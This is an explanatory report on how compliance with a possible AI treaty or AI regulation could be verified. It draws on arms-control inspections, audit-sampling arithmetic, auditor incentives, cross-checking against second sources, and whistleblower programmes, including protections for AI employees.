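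Other treaties avoid accusations by giving each side a fixed number of inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 a year. Neither side had to give a reason for an inspection, so requesting one caused no offence, and refusing one would have been an obvious breach.

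The INF Treaty also allowed permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. According to Andersson Sundén and his co-authors, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked that no banned missiles left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

These quotas applied to sites that each side had declared, so they offered little direct protection against secret sites. The inspections also depended on continued consent. INF inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty five years later. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The treaty expired in February 2026.

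The Uppsala analysis covered 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an international body did the inspecting in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, an international body did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases. International inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. All 10 clauses protecting spy satellites and similar surveillance from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-state treaties.

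Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, which would rely first on continuous remote monitoring and use visits as a backup. The figures only partly support this, because they cover what negotiators wrote into treaties and not which mechanisms caught anyone. Several mechanisms can also come from the same treaty, so 99 mechanisms are weaker evidence than 99 independent cases. An AI agreement might begin with only the United States and China, in which case the record supports having the two governments inspect each other.

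### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

Governments often resist inspections, even though inspections may protect both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access needed to reassure a rival can also help that rival win a war. They model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it.

In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. Success brings the cheating state a gain, D, and each attempt costs it k. If the programme comes to light, the state loses S, its reward for keeping the agreement. Monitors detect an unfinished programme with probability τ, and a finished one always becomes visible. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state has no reason to cheat if:

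(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λD − k

The faster a secret programme is likely to succeed, the better monitors must be at detecting it. Suppose S is 10, D is 40 and k is 1. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If its chance of success is 20%, they need about a 63% chance.

This sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, because beyond some point the inspecting state would learn so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement can work. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some workable level of access would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

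Challenge inspections can go badly, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes to develop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included his palaces and the offices of the agency that concealed weapons work and guarded him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had reason to fear inspections. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

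Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. Their claim is hard to test, since the United States also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. But the case shows that refusing an inspection is weak evidence of guilt on its own. North Korea's refusal was stronger evidence because the samples had already contradicted its declaration.

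The INF negotiations show that better-designed inspections can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. Negotiators later settled on narrower access, including a sensor at the factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that this left room for some cheating, but both governments decided to accept that risk.

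### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI and begins with a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed visits to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

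Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and request managed access if something looked wrong. But the same data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so inspectors checking whether a run crossed a threshold might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, or where its bottlenecks are.

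In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how such mixed civilian and military uses affect arms control. Daley uses their work to compare missiles in silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centres between the two because they are large and visible, but the work inside them is mixed.

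Daley adds a feedback loop to Coe and Vaynman's argument. A state that fears spying limits what it discloses. This leaves its rival less certain, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up this loop because it helps inspectors detect violations but also helps them extract secrets from data that looked harmless, including data they collected years earlier. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

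He suggests that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore secrets. He also wants both sides to test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether any of this would work against a determined government. The loop is also conjecture, since no AI inspection regime exists in which to observe it. The INF negotiations ended with less intrusive demands, so the loop is not inevitable when both governments want an agreement.

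### Challenge inspections for AI

The draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Challenge inspections would help find clusters that a state had hidden. A member with credible information could request one, and the suspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the treaty's council approving the request. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time. No member would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

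This is much faster than the chemical weapons procedure, and the draft closes the gap that lets people leave a site unsearched. But a search at the gate doesn't stop anyone from deleting files or sending them elsewhere over a network, and 24 hours is plenty of time for either. More seriously, the council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either of these countries, the two that matter most, could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas 31 governments must agree to stop one under the chemical weapons rules. The inspected state would also have a say over which inspectors came.

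A veto would look suspicious, and the draft lets both countries keep spying on each other. It also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a violator's chips. The IAEA had no such punishment in 1993, but a threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States is hard to believe because both have nuclear weapons.

The limit of 20 visits a year protects members from harassment, but a state could cheat more safely after its twentieth. Inspectors also need to know where to go. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 advanced chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Without a tip or a physical trace, even unlimited visits would not help much in finding these small clusters.

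The Uppsala proposal is designed to let inspections begin without an accusation. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that operators volunteer, and an unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to reveal its intelligence or risk offending a powerful state. However, inspectors would need to understand what they found, and people with that expertise may be hard to recruit. According to the analysis, senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors.

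False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If it monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, it would trigger 120 needless inspections a year. Keeping false alarms to 20 a year would require a monthly false-alarm rate below 0.17%, and lowering the rate that far would mean missing more real violations. Governments would also argue over where to set the trigger, much as they argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven. A cheat could then try to stay just below the trigger, or build a site with its own power supply that the network did not detect. Much of the data would also come from the governments and companies under suspicion.

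An automatic trigger also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Daley proposes that governments agree in advance on graduated consequences for violations, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. If refusing an inspection also triggered those consequences automatically, a state could no longer count on an ally to block them, but it could still leave the treaty, as North Korea threatened to do.

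## How much checking makes a false figure risky?

Most routine checks cover what a declaration contains, while challenge inspections look for what it left out. A state or developer may declare thousands of items, such as drums of uranium or computing jobs, and inspectors rarely have time to examine each one closely. They can instead check a random part of the list, which is called *audit sampling*. IAEA inspectors do this at nuclear sites by measuring some of the containers and comparing the results with the operator's declared contents.

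### The arithmetic of a sample

Suppose a list has N items, of which d are false, and an inspector checks n items at random. Any one false item escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspector accepts a probability b of missing them all, the number of checks needed is:

n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

The inspector needs to find only one false item to discredit the declaration and justify a closer look at the rest.

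Now suppose a developer declares 1,000 computing jobs, and a regulator accepts a 10% chance of missing every false one (b = 0.1).

| False jobs among the 1,000 | Checks needed (about) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 2 | 684 |
| 5 | 369 |
| 10 | 206 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 23 |

The formula gives slightly more checks than necessary, because it ignores that the pool of unchecked items shrinks with each check. The exact number for 10 false jobs is 205. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation would save IAEA inspectors at most three checks.

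The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the list if the share of false items stays the same. With 100,000 jobs, 1% of them false, the regulator needs about 230 checks, only 24 more than for 1,000 jobs. But finding a single false job among 100,000 would take 90,000 checks. Sampling therefore catches widespread falsification with few checks but is very poor at catching one decisive lie. This is a serious weakness for AI, because a developer may have only one training run that it wants to hide.

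Deterrence may require less than a 90% chance of detection. In the earlier example, where a lie gained $1 billion and discovery cancelled that gain and brought a $1.8 billion penalty, a 36% chance was enough. The regulator could reach that with about 43 checks if 10 job entries were false, but would need 357 if only one was. With a $10 billion penalty, 91 checks would deter even a single false entry.

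### How a liar would spread the falsification

A liar chooses how many items to falsify, so inspectors have to plan for the number that is worst for them. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain how the IAEA does this. Its inspectors assume that an operator wants to divert one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. The operator could empty a few containers, leaving few false items to find, or take a little from many containers, leaving more false items that are each harder to recognise.

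Small thefts are hard to detect because every measurement has some error. Inspectors treat a container's declaration as false only if the reading falls short of the declared amount by more than three times the instrument's typical error. A correctly declared container will fail that test about once in 740 measurements. Even so, an inspector who checked 206 correctly declared items would have about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm.

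If an operator declares that a cylinder holds 60 kilograms of uranium-235, an instrument with a typical error of 15% would raise an alarm only at a reading below 33 kilograms. If the operator had removed 12 kilograms, the alarm would go off less than 2% of the time. An instrument with a 2% error would detect the removal almost every time, but more precise measurements usually take longer or cost more. Inspectors therefore use a rough method on many items and precise methods on a few.

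Bevill and his co-authors work through an example of an enrichment plant, using invented but realistic figures. Inspectors measure 44 of the plant's 500 cylinders of enriched uranium and 29 of its 700 cylinders of depleted uranium. An operator planning a theft does best by taking nearly everything from one enriched cylinder, which inspectors have an 8.8% chance of measuring (44/500), and the rest from the depleted stock. Overall, inspectors have only an 11.2% chance of detecting the theft.

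The standard calculation also assumes that all items in a group are the same size. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that sizes usually vary somewhat, even for nuclear material. Computing jobs vary far more, and one training run may use more computing power than the other 999 jobs together. A regulator could check every job above a certain size and sample the rest. To hide a large run, a developer would have to disguise it as many small jobs, which makes sampling effective again. If it used 50 of them, about 45 checks would give the regulator a 90% chance of finding at least one.

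That calculation assumes that a check always detects a false job. If it does so only half the time, the regulator needs about 411 checks instead of 206 to find at least one of 10 false jobs. With a single false job, checking all 1,000 would still leave a 50% chance of missing it. Repeating the check helps only if it fails for a different reason each time. A car that can detect an emissions test will pass however often inspectors repeat it. For training runs, an inspector might re-run sampled parts of the computation and compare the results.

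### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An auditor who finds a false figure may also have reasons not to report it. In many industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who risks losing a client by reporting one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat.

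Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who were supposed to measure their pollution three times a year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched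 these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% in the back-checks.

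A plant may honestly report pollution just below the legal limit because it cleans up only as much as the law requires. In Gujarat, the back-checks ruled out that explanation. If many AI developers declared training runs slightly under 10²⁶ FLOP, California's regulators would need their own measurements to tell whether the developers had kept their runs below that level or underreported them.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. When an audit firm worked under both sets of rules at once, it reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid it. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

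About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for them. More truthful reporting reduced pollution mainly where a truthful report was likely to bring a heavy penalty.

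The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win business, and without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and under the old rules the dirtiest plants may have been among them.

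In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. A company that tests AI models faces the same temptation if developers choose it and pay its fees. A regulator could instead assign testers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all developers. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few leading developers and few people able to test their models, and some testers may hope to work for a developer later. Testers also need time to learn how a company's systems work. For audits this complex, the researchers suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

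### A second source for the same figure

Inspectors can catch even a single lie if someone else has already reported the same figure. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied this in Denmark, where employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest. The study covered more than 40,000 taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters warning of a possible audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

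The audits showed that people had hidden almost none of the income that a third party also reported, but a substantial share of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The earlier audits and the warning letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported. Most Danes were apparently honest about their wages because they had no realistic chance of getting away with a lie. The true difference in how much people hid of each kind of income was probably even larger, since auditors are likely to miss some cash payments.

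Comparing two sets of figures by computer costs very little, so the tax authority can do it for everybody. A regulator that could do the same for all 1,000 computing jobs would not need to sample them, and would catch the single false job that takes 900 checks to find by sampling.

The second source must have no reason to join in the lie. Danish employers usually want to report wages in full, because wages reduce their taxable profit. But an employer and a worker can agree on cash payments that neither reports. A cloud provider that rents chips to an AI developer has billing records that could contradict the developer's account of a training run. The provider is a less reliable source if it has also invested billions of dollars in the developer. A developer that owns its data centres has no such provider, although an electricity supplier may still meter its power.

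### When the false items are not on the list

Checking a sample of declared items cannot reveal an undeclared one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires countries to report how much of these chemicals they produce. According to those reports, production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had ended by the start of 2010. An inspector could have audited every figure in the reports without finding the factories that were still making CFC-11.

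Measurements of the air exposed them. Two scientific networks track CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. Old foam and refrigeration equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected its concentration to fall faster once production had stopped. By 2013 it was falling more slowly instead. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the networks, gives these estimates of emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

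| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) traced the emissions mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It combined frequent readings from two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, with models of how the wind carries pollution. Two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other a typical by-product of making it, rose and fell with CFC-11. This suggested that factories were producing new CFC-11 and that the emissions weren't only leaks from old foam.

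The measurements were less precise about how much of the increase came from there. NOAA attributes about half to eastern Asia, while Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021) puts eastern China's share at 60%. NOAA could not identify the regions responsible for the rest because the monitoring networks have gaps.

After scientists published the first findings in 2018, China announced renewed enforcement and inspections, as Axios reported. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their earlier level, and this drop accounted for about 60% of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points. Exposure probably contributed, but it may not have been the only cause. NOAA dates the fall in Chinese production to 2017 and 2018, so it could have started before the findings became public.

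The first public report also came late, about five years after emissions rose, and by then the producers had sold much of the gas. NOAA estimates that they and their customers added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of CFC-11, much of it in foam that will leak for years. The air samples could not show whether the Chinese government had lied. It may have believed its own reports while illegal factories hid their production from local inspectors, in which case the question is whether it should have known.

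CFC-11 is unusually easy to detect from outside. It has no significant natural source, lasts for decades, and spreads through air that anyone can sample. AI training leaves much more ambiguous traces. An unexplained rise in electricity use may reveal an undeclared data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers.

A regulator checking AI reports would need a complete list to sample from, an independent auditor, a second source for the same figures, and a way to tell true figures from false ones. Training runs come closest to meeting these conditions. Chip makers' sales records could help show whether a list of data centres is complete, and cloud companies and electricity suppliers have their own figures to compare with the developer's. A test score usually has no second source unless the developer lets an outsider test the model, and even then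 both testers may make the same mistake. Deployment claims often lack a complete list, because a regulator can't find unreported incidents by sampling the ones a developer reported.

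## When do insiders report a lie, and can they do so against a state?

Audit sampling can only test what a developer declared, but the developer's employees may know what it left out. An engineer who helped build a secret data centre can tell a regulator where it is, and a tester can describe the meeting where managers decided to skip the harder tests. But people often lose their jobs for reporting an employer and can be imprisoned for reporting a government. The United States has tried to encourage reporting by paying people who come forward.

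### What American whistleblowers can earn

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to catch suppliers who were cheating the Union army. It lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so the Justice Department can investigate before the company finds out. A company that loses usually pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not.

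In the year to September 2025, settlements and judgments under the act exceeded $6.8 billion and whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, both records, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Right Now Oregon's *False Claims Act recoveries hit record $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025* (2026) attributes more than $5.3 billion of the total to whistleblowers' suits. The government has not collected all of this money, because the total includes judgments under appeal, one of them a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Despite the record total, whistleblowers received less money, according to National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

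The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, runs a similar programme under a 2010 law. It brings the cases itself and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including about $255 million in the preceding 12 months.

Both programmes already cover some reports about AI, though Congress did not design them for that purpose. A developer that sold the army a model with faked test results could face a False Claims Act suit, and one that lied to investors about its model could face an SEC case. An employee who exposed a lie told only to California's Office of Emergency Services would receive no reward.

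### Who exposed 216 corporate frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined whether such rewards matter. It traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC only 7%.

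Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries. Hospitals and drug companies receive so much government money that an employee who discovers fraud there can often sue under the False Claims Act.

This suggests that rewards make a large difference, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The study included few healthcare cases, and more people may handle false medical bills than false company accounts. It also covered only frauds that somebody exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimates that only about one fraud in three comes to light. The estimate relies on the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients came under much closer scrutiny.

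### False tips, delay and retaliation

Rewards might attract false accusations. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, although two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A false tip wastes officials' time but rarely earns anything, because the SEC pays only after it collects a penalty. Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that stronger rewards led to more baseless suits. But the Justice Department declines to take over most whistleblower suits, which suggests that many are weak. An innocent company still has to pay lawyers to defend it.

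An employee might also let a fraud grow before reporting it, since the award is a share of the penalty. The False Claims Act discourages this by generally blocking later suits over the same fraud, so anyone who waits risks losing the whole award to a colleague. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. It is hard to measure how long insiders wait, because few records show when they first knew. Andrew Call and colleagues found in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) that regulators began proceedings sooner in cases with a whistleblower. That is some evidence against long delays, though those whistleblowers might have been able to report even earlier. Delay would do more harm with AI, because a liar can benefit within months.

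Retaliation is the best documented of these problems. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and his co-authors could identify the employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or cut their responsibilities. A reward therefore has to make up for a damaged career, which a share of a small fine cannot do. The maximum fine under California's AI law is $1 million, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000.

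The people who know most about a fraud have often taken part in it. Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS in Geneva, told US officials in 2007 how the bank helped Americans evade tax. UBS paid $780 million to settle the case. Birkenfeld spent about two and a half years in prison for his part in the scheme, then received $104 million from the US tax authority in 2012. Swiss bank secrecy laws covered his information, so a government can sometimes buy secrets that another country's law protects. But governments that are hiding a weapons programme punish insiders far more severely than Switzerland does.

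### Insiders who exposed state secrets

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona until 1985. American officials had visited the site repeatedly in the 1960s without finding its underground plutonium plant, reportedly because their hosts had hidden the lifts behind false walls. Vanunu secretly took about 60 photographs inside and gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. By then Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for almost 20 years. Experts who studied his evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

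Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu from London to Rome and kidnapped him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 Israel barred him from leaving the country. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and has not opened Dimona to international inspectors. It faced no serious penalty. Most governments had already suspected the truth, and the United States, Israel's main ally, preferred not to press it.

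The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov worked at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents known as Novichok. His job included checking that foreign spies could not detect the institute's work. In September 1992, as Russia prepared to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, revealed the project in a Moscow newspaper. It had been secret since it began in the early 1970s. The authorities jailed Mirzayanov and tried him for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994. He later moved to the United States.

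Russia did not declare any Novichok agents when it joined the convention. Members added them to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals only in 2019, after the attack in Salisbury and some 27 years after Mirzayanov's article.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its work on them under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which eventually employed more than 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat for more than a decade.

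Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the programme, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private rather than publish Pasechnik's account. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their Soviet hosts had already removed equipment, and they denied everything.

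Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later known as Ken Alibek, helped organise that deception. By his own account, he believed that the United States also had a secret programme until he visited American sites in December 1991 and saw that it did not. He left for the United States the next year and described production on a scale that surprised American officials, though experts still dispute some of his claims.

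Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia agreed to more visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s, and foreign inspectors never saw its main military laboratories. Pasechnik and Alibek gave up their careers and their country but avoided prison because they were abroad when they spoke.

These insiders told the truth, but governments acted on it only when they had other reasons to. The Soviet Union was collapsing and needed Western help, and that probably did more to bring about Yeltsin's admission than the defectors' evidence. The secrets had also lasted 15 to 20 years. If a government could hide a dangerous AI programme for that long, exposure would come far too late.

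### How many people can keep a secret?

Suppose that *k* people know a secret and each has a chance *q* of revealing it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks within the year is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 1%, 100 insiders have a 63% chance of exposing the secret within a year, but 20 insiders have only an 18% chance. Over a three-month training run, the chance with 100 insiders falls to 22%. In the earlier example of a $1 billion lie and a $1.8 billion penalty, deterrence required a 36% chance of exposure.

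Nobody knows what q is. The Soviet programme employed some 30,000 people over 15 years before Pasechnik spoke. If all of them count as insiders, that is about one decisive disclosure per 450,000 person-years, which is a very low rate. But most of the staff saw only a small part of the work. If just 500 understood that it broke the treaty, the rate rises to one per 7,500 person-years. At that rate, 100 such people would still have only a 1.3% chance of exposing the secret in a year.

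In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate q from three secrets that had come out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. His most cautious estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 100 insiders have a 0.04% chance of exposing a secret within a year. Grimes used the estimate to argue that very large conspiracies fail. His model gives a 95% chance that a Moon landing hoax involving 411,000 NASA workers would have been exposed within 3.7 years.

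Critics, including the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, have questioned Grimes's choice of cases. All three secrets came out, and excluding secrets that lasted makes q look too high. Grimes also counted about 30,000 NSA staff as insiders, although probably few of them knew about the surveillance programme, which makes q look too low. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so their study was hardly secret.

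His formula also wrongly uses the chance of exposure within a year as the average number of exposures per year, so that average can never exceed one, however many people know. With the simpler formula above, the same q gives the Moon hoax a 95% chance of exposure within about 1.8 years.

Both formulas assume that insiders act independently, which is unlikely. Colleagues share loyalties, fears and surveillance, and security officials choose them partly for their discretion. A colleague's disclosure may also encourage others to talk, and an arrest may silence everybody. Suppose that in half of all secret projects nobody would ever talk, and in the other half each person has a 2% chance of talking each year. The average q is still 1%, but 100 insiders now have a 43% chance of exposing the secret within a year, not 63%. Even with 10,000 insiders the chance would be only about 50%, because adding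 people makes no difference in the projects where nobody would talk.

Governments and regulators can influence q, unlike most other factors that determine detection. Rewards and legal protection should raise it, while confidentiality agreements and threats lower it.

### What AI employees can report now

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from the promise. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".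 They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that speaking up is risky.

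California's AI transparency act (SB 53) partly answers the open letter. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

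An engineer who knows that a FLOP count is false may therefore fall outside SB 53's special protection. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if they reported a suspected legal violation to the government. Contractors have weaker protection, and no whistleblower receives a share of the fine.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and officials can send questions back through the system. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The EU pays no rewards, and its rules probably offer little help to an employee in San Francisco with an American contract.

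Congress has been considering two relevant bills, and as of early December 2026 neither appears to have become law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former AI workers who make disclosures to the federal government, including Congress, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office. It offers them no rewards. The bill was still in committee a year later, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

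In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) identify people the bill could leave unprotected, including outside evaluators whom developers hire to test their models and employees who report breaches of US state AI laws. Both gaps matter for misreporting because evaluators can contradict a developer's published scores, and the main American reporting duties are in state law.

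The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has advanced further. It concerns smuggled AI chips, which a government or company could use to build an undeclared data centre. A House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (WTFVote, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed its own version without objection on 20 May (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). In June, Representative Thomas Kean proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill.

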